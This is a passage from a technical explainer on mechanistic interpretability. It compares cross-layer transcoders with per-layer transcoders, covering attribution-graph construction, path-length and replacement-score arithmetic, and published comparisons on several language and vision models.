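Neighboring layers may also compute one feature together. The MLPs of layers 5, 6 and 7 read nearly the same residual stream, so they could act like a single MLP with three times as many neurons, with each layer supplying part of the result without needing the others' output. Lindsey and colleagues discuss this idea under the name cross-layer superposition in their 2024 note on crosscoders in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

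Suppose each of the three MLPs writes the same direction, plus some error because its neurons also serve other features. If the errors differ, they partly cancel when the outputs add up in the residual stream, so the sum has proportionally less error than any one layer's output. Here too, a CLT could replace three per-layer features with one.

This explanation predicts that a feature writes strongly to a few consecutive layers and little after that. It fits features that write to only a few layers better than those that write strongly all the way to the end of the model.

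### Linear response

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest another possibility, that an MLP layer is partly linear and cross-layer decoders capture the linear part. If an earlier feature adds $a\,d$ to the stream, where $a$ is its activation and $d$ its decoder vector, the output of a later MLP changes by approximately

$$\text{MLP}^l(x + a\,d) - \text{MLP}^l(x) \approx a\,J^l d$$

where $J^l$ is the matrix of derivatives of the MLP's output with respect to its input. If $J^l$ varies little from prompt to prompt, the MLP adds about $a\,J^l d$ whenever the feature is active, and the CLT can store $J^l d$ as the feature's decoder vector for layer $l$. (The layers in between respond too, which adds further terms.)

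An MLP made of nonlinear neurons can have a large linear part. For a ReLU whose input follows a standard normal distribution, the best straight-line fit explains 73% of the variance in the output. The fit is worse for neurons that are rarely active, and explains only 9% if the average input is two standard deviations below zero.

On this account, a feature's decoder vectors could change direction in later layers, for example from a direction for Copenhagen to one for Denmark. But for each pair of layers, the same matrix would predict the new direction for every feature. Amplification is the special case in which the matrix only makes the original vector larger.

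Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also point out a problem with their hypothesis. Skip connections should capture a linear response much more efficiently, yet skip transcoders did worse than CLTs in attribution graphs. The reconstruction errors that skip connections pass on may explain part of the difference.

Another possible answer is that the response is roughly linear for each feature but differs between features. A skip connection uses one matrix for all tokens, while a feature's decoder vectors need to fit only the tokens where that feature is active. Suppose a neuron is active only in text about geography. It would respond to a Copenhagen feature's write almost every time, but its average response over all text would be close to zero. If this is right, linear maps shared by all features would miss much of what separate decoders capture.

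### Telling the explanations apart

Each of the three explanations can be true of different features in the same model. They predict different decoders, and different behavior in later MLPs if a researcher removes a feature's first write from the original model's residual stream.

| Explanation | Direction of later writes | Layers reached | Effect of removing the first write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Same as the first | As many as still use the information | Later MLPs write less in that direction |
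| Joint computation | Mostly the same | A few neighboring layers | Later MLPs write about the same as before |
| Linear response | Can change, but by one rule for all features | Any | Later outputs change in proportion to what is missing |

Contribution maps can't distinguish between these explanations. The credit that neighboring layers get for patch tokens would fit joint computation, and the first layer's lasting share would fit amplification, but a linear response could produce either pattern. The removal experiment is more informative because later MLPs' output should stay much the same only under joint computation. If their output did change, a multi-step circuit could still be the cause, with a later MLP turning the first write into something new.

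The shared rule in the linear account can be checked from a trained CLT's weights alone. After excluding dead features and the weakest writes, one would choose a pair of layers, fit a single matrix that predicts features' later-layer decoder vectors from their own-layer ones, and test it on held-out features. If the matrix predicted those well, most of the separate decoders would be redundant. If it failed, the response could still be linear for each feature separately, but no single matrix could replace the decoders.

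## How shared outputs shorten the paths in an attribution graph

In an attribution graph, one cross-layer feature can replace a chain of per-layer features. How much this shortens the paths depends on what the graph's edges measure, which depends on how researchers build the graph.

### A version of the model for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues start by running the original model on the prompt and recording its internal values. They then build a local replacement model, which is valid for that prompt only. It differs from the original in three ways:

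1. The CLT's reconstructions replace the MLP outputs.
2. Each attention head keeps the attention weights it had in the recorded run, and each normalization step divides by the same number as before.
3. At every layer and token position, an error term adds back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction.

In the earlier example, the first MLP adds 1 but its reconstruction adds only 0.9, so the error term supplies the missing 0.1. Adding the errors back everywhere makes all the activations and output logits match the original model's exactly.

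This match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the CLT is good. Even a CLT with no active features would match, because the error terms would supply the entire output of every MLP. The match also holds only for the recorded run. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

### Why a feature's input is a plain sum

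When the attention weights and normalization are held constant and features replace the MLPs, only additions and fixed linear maps lie between where one feature writes to the residual stream and where another reads from it.

A feature's value before JumpReLU is therefore the sum of separate contributions from everything earlier:

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

Here $t$ is the target feature, $s$ runs over all the sources, and $E_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the edge between them. (CLTs with an encoder bias add a constant.) JumpReLU then either passes $h_t$ on or sets it to zero. This is the only nonlinear step left, and it comes after the sum, so each source's share of the credit is unambiguous.

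The graph has four kinds of nodes:

- Token embeddings are the inputs that a researcher hopes to trace everything back to.
- Active features appear once for each token position where they are active.
- Error nodes stand for the error terms, with one for each layer and position.
- Output nodes stand for the likeliest next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues include enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, and usually need fewer than three.

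Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there without showing what caused the error.

### The edge formula

Let the source be a feature at layer $\ell_s$ with activation $a_s$, and let the target be a feature at layer $\ell_t$ with encoder vector $e_t$. Write $d_s^{\ell}$ for the decoder vector with which the source writes to layer $\ell$. The edge weight is

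$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t \cdot \left(J^{\ell \to \ell_t}\, d_s^{\ell}\right)$$

The matrix $J^{\ell \to \ell_t}$ is the fixed linear map from the MLP output of layer $\ell$, at the source's token position, to the target's input. The formula sums the source's writes at every layer from the source's own layer to the one just before the target's. It stops there because the target reads the residual stream before the MLP in its own layer adds to it.

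A per-layer feature writes once, so its edge weight has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses per-layer transcoders, computes the weight from one decoder vector, one frozen map and one encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same calculation for their circuits.

If the source and target are at the same position and no attention head is involved, $J$ is the identity, apart from the constant rescaling. The edge is then the activation times the dot product of $e_t$ with the sum of the decoder vectors written so far. In the doubling example, the cross-layer feature writes 1, 2 and 4 along one direction. Now add a reader, a feature whose encoder is a unit vector in that direction, at different depths:

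| Reader placed after | From the embedding | From the cross-layer feature | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second MLP | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third MLP | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The same feature, with the same activation, has edges with weights of 1, 3 and 7 to otherwise identical targets. The weight of an edge in a CLT graph therefore depends on how many of the source feature's writes come before the target.

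If the source and target are at different token positions, an attention head has to carry the contribution between them. $J$ is then a sum over all possible routes. At each step of a route, the vector either stays in the stream at its current position or passes through a head, which multiplies it by the head's attention weight and fixed linear map. A head can carry only what was written before it runs. Suppose a head in the third layer gives a weight of 0.5 to the source's position and copies the direction unchanged. Attention comes before the MLP within a layer, so the head picks up the writes of 1 and 2 but not the write of 4. A reader at the head's position then receives 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 1.5 from the feature.

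The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs without adding up the routes one by one. It runs one backward pass from a target, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, to get the exact weights of all the target's incoming edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to block gradients at the frozen parts and at the feature activations. Blocking them at the activations keeps each edge direct, since a contribution that passes through another feature belongs to a path with two or more edges.

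Building a full graph takes one backward pass for every active feature and output node. To save time on long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the outputs and repeatedly expand the features that currently seem most influential, leaving the rest unexplored.

### From edges to influence

Most features affect the output through other features, so a single edge doesn't show how much a node matters. To measure influence over whole paths, Ameisen and colleagues first convert each node's inputs into shares:

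$$A_{ts} = \frac{|E_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |E_{u \to t}|}$$

The shares for any node with inputs add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If feature $t$ supplies half of the output's input, and feature $s$ supplies a quarter of feature $t$'s input, the path from $s$ through $t$ to the output has a strength of 1/8.

Multiplying the matrix $A$ by itself gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The total influence over paths of every length is

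$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The closed form lets a computer find all the influences with one matrix inversion. The series is finite because edges between features always lead to a later layer. In a model with $L$ layers, a path from an embedding to the output has at most $L + 1$ edges.

This is like a random walk backward from the output. At each node, the walk moves to one of the node's sources with a probability equal to that source's share. It ends at a token embedding or an error node, the only nodes without inputs. A node's influence on the output is the probability that the walk visits it.

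Three measures of a graph follow from this. Let $p_k$ be the total strength of all paths with $k$ edges from any embedding to the output.

- The replacement score is $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + \dots$, the probability that the walk ends at an embedding rather than an error node.
- The average path length is the average of $k$ weighted by $p_k$, or the expected number of steps in the walks that end at an embedding.
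- The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from features and embeddings instead of errors, averaged over the nodes that have inputs and weighted by their influence on the output.

If there are several output nodes, all three measures weight them by probability. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies the two scores to graphs made from sparse autoencoders. It contrasts the scores, which measure how much of the computation the features account for as a whole, with interventions, which test whether individual edges are right.

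Taking absolute values can make contributions that cancel look very influential. If a node receives 5 from one source and −4 from another, its net input is only 1, but the sources get shares of 5/9 and 4/9. Cross-layer features hide some of this cancellation, because the edge formula adds up a feature's writes before the absolute value is taken. Suppose the model writes +3 in some direction at one layer and −2 at the next. Two per-layer features would have edges of 3 and −2 to a later node, and their absolute values add up to 5. One cross-layer feature that did both would have an edge of 1. The CLT graph would be simpler, but it wouldn't show that the model wrote something and then mostly erased it.

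### Path length in the doubling example

Now place the reader after all three MLPs, where it reads a size of 8, and treat it as the output. With per-layer features, the inputs are:

| Node | From the embedding | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | 4 |
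| Reader | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The average path length to each node is 1 plus the average path length to its sources, weighted by their shares. Paths to feature 1 have length 1. Half of feature 2's input comes straight from the embedding and half comes through feature 1, so its average is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 1.5$. For feature 3 the average is $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5 = 2$. For the reader it is

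$$1 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 2.5$$

With one cross-layer feature, the reader gets 1 directly from the embedding and 7 from the feature, whose only input is the embedding. One eighth of the influence travels along a path with one edge, and seven eighths along a path with two:

$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times 1 + \tfrac{7}{8} \times 2 = 1.875$$

The difference grows with the number of doublings. Each MLP doubles the direction, so half of what leaves it was already in the stream and half is new. With per-layer features, a walk backward from the reader has an even chance of passing through each MLP's feature, so each MLP adds half an edge on average. After $n$ doublings, the average length is

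$$1 + \frac{n}{2}$$

With a cross-layer feature, only $1/2^n$ of the reader's input comes directly from the embedding and the rest takes two edges, which gives

$$2 - 2^{-n}$$

| Doublings | Per-layer features | One cross-layer feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.999 |
| 17 | 9.5 | 2.000 |

The per-layer average grows without limit, while the cross-layer average never reaches 2. With a single MLP, the two are equal because there is no later layer to write to.

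Real MLPs are unlikely to double a direction at every layer. If each one adds only 10% of the current size, as in the earlier example, the walk has a 1/11 chance of passing through each per-layer feature. After 20 layers, the average path length is about 2.8 with per-layer features and 1.85 with a cross-layer feature. Slow amplification still lengthens the paths, but by much less than doubling does.

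### Errors matter more on long paths

So far, the example has had no reconstruction errors. Suppose instead that every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes and that the other sources share the remaining 80% in the same proportions as before. A path with $k$ edges then keeps $0.8^k$ of its strength, because the walk has a 20% chance of ending at an error node at each step.

| Measure, with three doublings | Per-layer features | One cross-layer feature |
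|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Average path length | 2.33 | 1.85 |

Completeness is the same in both graphs because it is calculated from each node's inputs separately. The replacement score is higher for the cross-layer feature only because its paths are shorter. With ten doublings, the replacement score would be 0.64 for the cross-layer feature and 0.28 in the other graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit". Replacement scores are generally lower than completeness scores. For example, the CLTs that Draye and colleagues trained had a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95.

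A CLT can therefore have a better replacement score than a set of per-layer transcoders without reconstructing anything more accurately. This still helps with tracing, because a researcher who follows paths back from the output will reach the input more often. But the researcher can't tell from the score whether the model itself uses the shorter paths.

The errors also reduced the average path length for the per-layer transcoders in this example, from 2.5 to 2.33, although the paths are the same. Long paths are more likely to end at an error node, and the average excludes paths that do. Measured path lengths are therefore somewhat too low, probably more so for per-layer transcoders, because they have more long paths.

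### Measured path lengths

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders for their 18-layer model, each with 10 million features in total. On a prompt that asks for an analogy between capitals and countries, the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

The reduction is proportionally larger when counted in features rather than edges, because a path with $k$ edges passes through $k - 1$ features. An average path passes through about 1.3 features in the CLT graph and 2.7 in the per-layer graph, so a reader has about half as many features to interpret per path. In the doubling example, a path through a single cross-layer feature has 2 edges. The CLT's average path length is above 2, so some influence must still pass through two or more features in sequence.

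One prompt could be unrepresentative, and this one may have been chosen because it illustrates the effect well, so a comparison over many prompts from ordinary text is better evidence. For each path length, Ameisen and colleagues added up the influence of all paths up to that length, divided it by the total influence of the embeddings, and averaged the result over the prompts. They did this for the CLT, the per-layer transcoders, and the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. Paths up to a given length accounted for more of the influence in the CLT than in the other two.

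Dividing each curve by the total influence of the embeddings makes every curve rise to 1, so the comparison reflects only the lengths of paths that start at the embeddings. Without this step, a CLT would look better partly because less of its influence comes from errors.

Ameisen and colleagues treat these curves as evidence that several MLPs often work together on one computational step, with amplification as the most extreme case. The curves fit that explanation, but a CLT would also produce short paths if it replaced a sequence of different steps with direct connections, so we can't tell which explanation is right from path length alone.

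### The Copenhagen chain

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", probably the same one as in the path-length comparison, the CLT graph collapses the seven Copenhagen steps of the per-layer graph into Copenhagen features at layer 1. In the simplified drawing by Ameisen and colleagues, the path then has three edges, from the input token to the Copenhagen features, from those to a Denmark feature at layer 8, and from Denmark to the output.

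The extra decoders let a Copenhagen feature write at layers 1 to 7, and the edge formula adds up all these writes in a single edge to the Denmark feature, which reads the residual stream at layer 8. In the per-layer graph, the same contribution is spread over Copenhagen features at several layers, each of which also receives input from the earlier ones.

In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other in later layers. The shorter CLT graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph has removed part of the real computation along with the repetition. Lange and colleagues study this risk directly in a small model with a known circuit.

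### Less grouping by hand

Shorter paths also reduce manual work. Researchers group features that play the same role on a prompt into what Ameisen and colleagues call a supernode. Hanna and colleagues still describe labeling features and building supernodes as highly manual, so it helps if training has already merged copies such as the Copenhagen features.

A CLT merges copies of a feature in different layers, but not similar features in the same layer. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues had to group them by hand.

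A cross-layer feature also can't write to other token positions. If an attention head copies information to a later token, features there may have to represent the same concept again, so CLT graphs can still contain some repetition. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, the strongest input to one basketball feature comes from another basketball feature at layer 7, apparently on an earlier token.

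### Fewer broken chains

If a transcoder has not learned one of the features in a chain, an error node supplies the missing output and the trace stops there. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking. Longer chains are more likely to have a missing feature.

The doubling example gives a sense of the size of this effect. In the per-layer version, half of the influence passes through each of the three features, so losing any one of them makes half of the influence untraceable. If each feature has an independent 10% chance of being missing, the traceable share averages

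$$(1 - 0.05)^3 \approx 0.86$$

For the cross-layer feature, it averages $1 - 0.1 \times \tfrac{7}{8} \approx 0.91$. With ten doublings, the averages are 0.60 and 0.90.

The cross-layer version does better on average but loses more from a single failure. If its one feature is missing, seven eighths of the influence becomes untraceable. A real CLT might lose less, because a feature that starts at the second layer could take over most of the writing. The assumption that both kinds of transcoder miss features equally often may also be wrong. Per-layer transcoders have a separate chance to learn the concept at each layer, but every copy uses part of their capacity.

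### What stays complex after pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by its share of the target node's input, multiplied by that node's influence, and keep the top edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. They chose both thresholds by hand. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges.

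For a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", different node thresholds gave these results:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruned nodes count as errors in the completeness scores here. The first cut, from 236 nodes to 137, lowers the score by only 0.04. Going from 55 nodes to 27 removes far fewer nodes but lowers the score by 0.12, because the nodes left by then matter more.

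Most graphs are bigger than this one, typically with hundreds of nodes and thousands of edges after pruning, even on fairly short prompts. Cross-layer features make individual paths shorter, but they don't reduce the number of things that affect a feature. In the "DAG" graph, one feature promotes continuations that start with "DA". Its strongest input is a "Digital" feature with a weight of 0.098, followed by an "Analytics" feature with 0.083, an error node with 0.071, and more than a dozen weaker inputs. The graph supports the claim that this feature combines "Digital" with "Analytics", but most of the feature's input comes from elsewhere.

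One feature can also affect another along several paths. These paths may differ in length, and some may increase the target's activation while others reduce it. Adding up a feature's writes removes the paths that run through copies of the same feature. Paths through features with different meanings remain, and a researcher has to weigh them against each other to work out the overall effect.

Path length doesn't capture the complexity of attention. A single edge can combine routes through several heads in different layers, and the graph doesn't separate them. The graph also doesn't show why a head attended where it did, because the local replacement model takes the attention weights as given. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". A simple attention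 circuit known from smaller models would find the earlier "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" before. If Haiku uses a similar circuit, the short path leaves out the most interesting part of the computation, whichever kind of transcoder is used.

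## Measured gains over one transcoder per layer

How a CLT compares with per-layer transcoders depends a lot on what researchers hold equal. Anthropic's 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so either design covers 17 layers. Per-layer transcoders need 17 encoder matrices and 17 decoder matrices, while a CLT needs 17 and 153. With the same number of features, the CLT therefore has five times as many weights and, without sparse decoding, takes about 5.8 times as many operations per training token. Its results could be better simply because it is bigger.

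### Equal numbers of features

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. As in the path-length comparison, they included the model's own neurons as a baseline. CLTs beat per-layer transcoders on reconstruction error at a given sparsity and on two automated interpretability scores. Both designs did much better than the neurons.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88, or about five active features per layer. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. Haiku's CLT had almost twice the error despite having three times as many features, probably because a more capable model has more to represent. Error fell in both models as the CLTs grew, but the researchers also trained larger CLTs for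 longer, so the extra features may not account for all of the improvement.

A harder test is to run the full replacement model, with no error terms and with attention allowed to change in response to the reconstructions, and see whether it predicts the same next token as the original. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original on 50% of prompts, and CLTs matched more often than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out confident predictions makes the test harder, but leaving out wrong ones probably makes it easier, so the figure could be higher or lower on unfiltered text.

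Barez and colleagues still cite about 50% in their November 2026 survey. Goodfire reports 59% token accuracy for a CLT on GPT-2 Small with about 590,000 features and an L0 of 79, and considers this consistent with Anthropic's result. Goodfire's study has no per-layer baseline, so it supports the general level of agreement but doesn't show that CLTs do better than per-layer transcoders.

### Graph scores

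Ameisen and colleagues also compared attribution graphs from the two designs, again with 10 million features each. One of their examples is "Examiner interviews are available via", a stock phrase from the US patent office that the model completes with "telephone":

| Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, as in the doubling example, so the large difference in replacement score must come mostly from path length.

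The two scores are enough to estimate how much of the gap comes from shorter paths. In the random walk described earlier, the chance of ending at an error node equals the average number of steps times the average chance of hitting an error at each step. For the CLT, the chance of ending at an error node is 0.39 and the chance per step is 0.20, which implies about 1.95 steps. For the per-layer transcoders, the corresponding chances are 0.63 and 0.22, which imply about 2.9 steps. If the per-layer walk had also taken 1.95 steps, its replacement score would have been about 0.57 instead of 0.37. By this estimate, shorter paths explain about 0.20 of the 0.24 gap, and fewer errors per step explain the other 0.04.

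Ameisen and colleagues averaged both scores over 260 prompts from the same filtered set, because one prompt can't show how large the gap usually is. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change in method they tried. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

### Equal training cost

These comparisons leave open whether the extra weights are a good use of resources. A CLT needs 5.8 times as many operations per token as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Training a CLT with about 1.7 million features therefore takes as much compute as training per-layer transcoders with 10 million on the same number of tokens. The smaller CLT would also have slightly fewer weights in total, although it would have to hold them all in memory at once. To justify the extra weights, it would have to perform at least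 as well with about a sixth of the features.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some metrics and about equally well on others. They explain that a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires. This is plausible if per-layer transcoders use much of their capacity on copies of the same concept, as in the Copenhagen chain.

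Sparse decoding, which Anthropic didn't use, might widen the CLTs' advantage. But the equal-compute result comes from a company with large clusters and well-tuned training code. A group with only a few GPUs may find that per-layer transcoders need fewer resources in practice.

### GPT-2 and Llama with similar numbers of weights

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the gain remains when CLTs have no more weights than per-layer transcoders. On GPT-2, the per-layer transcoders had four times as many features as the CLTs but a similar number of weights, about 2.4 billion versus 2.3 billion. Both designs trained on 100 million tokens, and their operations per token were within 8% of each other, so they also used similar amounts of training compute.

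The researchers then compared replacement scores over a range of sparsity levels. GPT-2 produces an unusually large vector at the first token, which distorts the scores, so they put an end-of-text token in front of each prompt and left that token out of the attribution.

CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders when hundreds of features or fewer were active per token, but the per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The ranking was the same on Llama-3.2-1B.

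The CLT's relative size probably helps explain why the gap is smaller on GPT-2 than on the telephone prompt. On the telephone prompt, the CLT had as many features as the per-layer transcoders and five times the weights, whereas on GPT-2 it had a quarter as many features and slightly fewer weights. The models, prompts and amounts of training also differ, so the number of weights may not explain all of the difference.

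The GPT-2 comparison could also be somewhat unfair to per-layer transcoders. They had four times as many features to train on the same 100 million tokens, and many of those features must activate rarely. Longer training might help them more than it would help the CLT. For comparison, Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest CLT for the 18-layer model on about 3 billion tokens.

Within each design, lower reconstruction error generally went with a higher replacement score, but the relationship differed between designs. Reconstruction error is therefore useful for comparing two CLTs but less reliable for comparing a CLT with per-layer transcoders. It remains the usual training target partly because optimizing the replacement score directly is difficult. Draye and colleagues tried this and got unstable, noisy results.

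The CLTs that Draye and colleagues trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Together with their graph scores, this suggests that other groups can train working CLTs with public code. Draye and colleagues report no per-layer baseline, so their results don't show an advantage over one transcoder per layer.

### Vision transformers

Chatzoudis and colleagues found almost no difference between the designs in a 12-layer CLIP model that divides images into 32-pixel patches. They replaced the MLP outputs with each design's reconstructions, let the errors carry forward, and measured how often the model still chose the right label for an image. They kept 128 active features per token at each layer for both designs but didn't match the number of weights. At equal width, a 12-layer CLT has 3.75 times as many weights as 12 single-layer transcoders.

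The table gives accuracy with all 12 MLPs replaced, either for the class token alone or for every token:

| Dataset | Original model | Class token, per-layer | Class token, CLT | All tokens, per-layer | All tokens, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.40% | 61.74% | 53.89% | 51.12% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.22% | 43.36% | 39.54% | 39.12% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.46% | 80.86% | 70.10% | 68.90% |

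Replacing only the class token's MLP outputs barely changed accuracy with either design. CLTs did slightly better in 11 of 12 such comparisons across datasets and ranges of layers, but never by more than half a percentage point. Replacing the outputs for all tokens lowered accuracy by about 4 to 12 points, and per-layer transcoders did better on all three datasets. When the researchers replaced outputs in only the last five layers, CLTs did slightly better.

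CLTs may have gained so little because the transcoders were allowed many active features, which reduces the need for writes from earlier layers. These transcoders had 1,536 active features per token across 12 layers, well above the range where CLTs did better on GPT-2. The experiment measured only accuracy, so CLTs could still have produced simpler graphs.

The accuracy lost under full replacement depends heavily on the underlying model. In a version with 16-pixel patches, a CLT trained the same way lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy by 3.4 points instead of 11.5, and its reconstructions explained about 94.5% of the variance instead of 90%. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that smaller patches give each token less to represent. Patch size affected the results of full replacement more than the choice between CLTs and per-layer transcoders did.

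### What counts as equally sparse

Even comparing at equal L0 isn't neutral, because a CLT feature counts once toward L0 but can write to many layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by counting in three ways. They compared both kinds of transcoder with their own method, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations, on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

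Suppose 10 features are active at each of the four layers, both in a CLT and in per-layer transcoders. The two look equally sparse by this count. With per-layer transcoders, each MLP reconstruction uses 10 features. With a CLT, the first reconstruction uses 10 and the last uses 40, for an average of 25, so the CLT looks 2.5 times as dense by features per reconstruction. It looks 1.75 times as dense by active weights, because a per-layer feature has two vectors, an encoder and a decoder, while a CLT feature in this model has 3.5 on average.

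L0 seems the most relevant count for someone reading an attribution graph, because each active feature is one thing to interpret. But a feature whose decoder vectors point in different directions has a more complicated effect than a per-layer feature. L0 doesn't measure this added complexity, which partly explains a CLT's advantage at equal L0.

Bushnaq and colleagues also measured whether two training runs with different random seeds find the same features. They matched each feature to its most similar counterpart in the other run and averaged the cosine similarities. When they trained the transcoders in the usual way, to reconstruct each layer's output, the average was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for CLTs. When they trained them to match the model's predictions instead, the averages fell to 0.44 and 0.35.

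So per-layer features were more reproducible, at least in this small model. One possible reason is that a CLT can read a persistent concept at any of several layers, and two runs may learn to read it at different ones. Both runs' features could still be right, but the lower reproducibility is a reason not to treat one CLT's features as the only natural way to divide up the computation.

Experiments by Bushnaq and colleagues also show why matching the original model's predictions is a weak test for a transcoder trained to match them. They trained per-layer transcoders on this objective while each encoder read the original residual stream. When transcoders replaced all four MLPs and the encoders still read that stream, the model's loss rose by as little as 0.18. When the encoders instead read a stream that contained earlier reconstruction errors, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders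 trained on the altered stream did badly on the original one, and CLTs followed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors. Anthropic trained its CLTs only on layer-by-layer reconstruction, so its 50% figure doesn't have this problem.

### A check against a known circuit

Goodfire tested whether a CLT finds known structure in a model, which none of these measures shows. The test used GPT-2 Small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced much of this behavior to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

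Goodfire built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest direct effects on the ten most likely outputs. It then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and measured how much each feature promoted every possible two-digit ending.

The graph led to relevant features without the specially designed experiments used in the earlier study. The feature with the strongest effect on the output "18" tends to activate on larger years in passages full of dates, including one written in Roman numerals. Another activates before larger numbers in general, such as prices and percentages.

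In other respects, the features looked different from the neurons. The neurons' effects clearly depended on the starting year, but the top feature promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of it. For example, it could promote 62 after a starting year of 90. Other features were narrow. One affected the output only for starting years between 6 and 14, and another only for 11.

Some features didn't seem to fit the task. One promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another, which had the sixth-strongest effect on the output "20", promoted even endings after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it activated between contrasting words, such as on "and" in "pros and cons".

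Goodfire suggests that selecting features from a single prompt may have included distractors that an average over many prompts would remove. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrow features probably come from the pressure toward sparsity. If a feature that handles only the year 11 lets the transcoder use fewer features on that prompt, training will tend to favor it, even if the model uses a more general mechanism. Per-layer transcoders face the same pressure, so this problem isn't specific to CLTs.

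The study is decent evidence that CLTs can find the right part of a known computation. It's weaker evidence that they describe the mechanism correctly, because Goodfire hand-picked the clearest and most interesting features and the overall picture was less tidy than the earlier one. It also had no per-layer baseline, so it can't show that writing to many layers helped.

### Which gains other groups have found

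The best-supported gain is the CLT's higher replacement score at a given L0. Anthropic found it at equal numbers of features, and the multi-lab project found it at similar numbers of weights on two other models. The project's report shares authors with Anthropic's paper, but none of the five people credited with the report's transcoder design section worked on that paper. McDougall and colleagues' results on Gemma 3 also favored CLTs. The size of the gain is less certain, and the GPT-2 results suggest that much of the gap at equal numbers of features comes from the CLT's extra weights.

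The evidence for better agreement under full replacement comes mainly from Anthropic, and the vision study found slightly worse agreement for CLTs when it replaced every layer for every token. The higher interpretability scores come only from Anthropic. Anthropic also first claimed that CLTs are worth the compute needed to train them, and the GPT-2 comparison supports this because the two designs needed nearly the same number of operations.

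There is less evidence from larger models. The 2026 study of Qwen3-8B-Base compared ways of choosing a CLT's active features. Even the version it calls "Per-Layer TopK" is a CLT, so the study doesn't show how per-layer transcoders would have scored. Many researchers still use per-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, from April 2026, uses them to study how planning changes with model size, and a month earlier Draye and colleagues described published applications of CLTs as still limited. For a study that needs transcoders for several models, a modest gain in replacement score may not justify training a CLT for each one.

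## How to change a feature that writes to many layers

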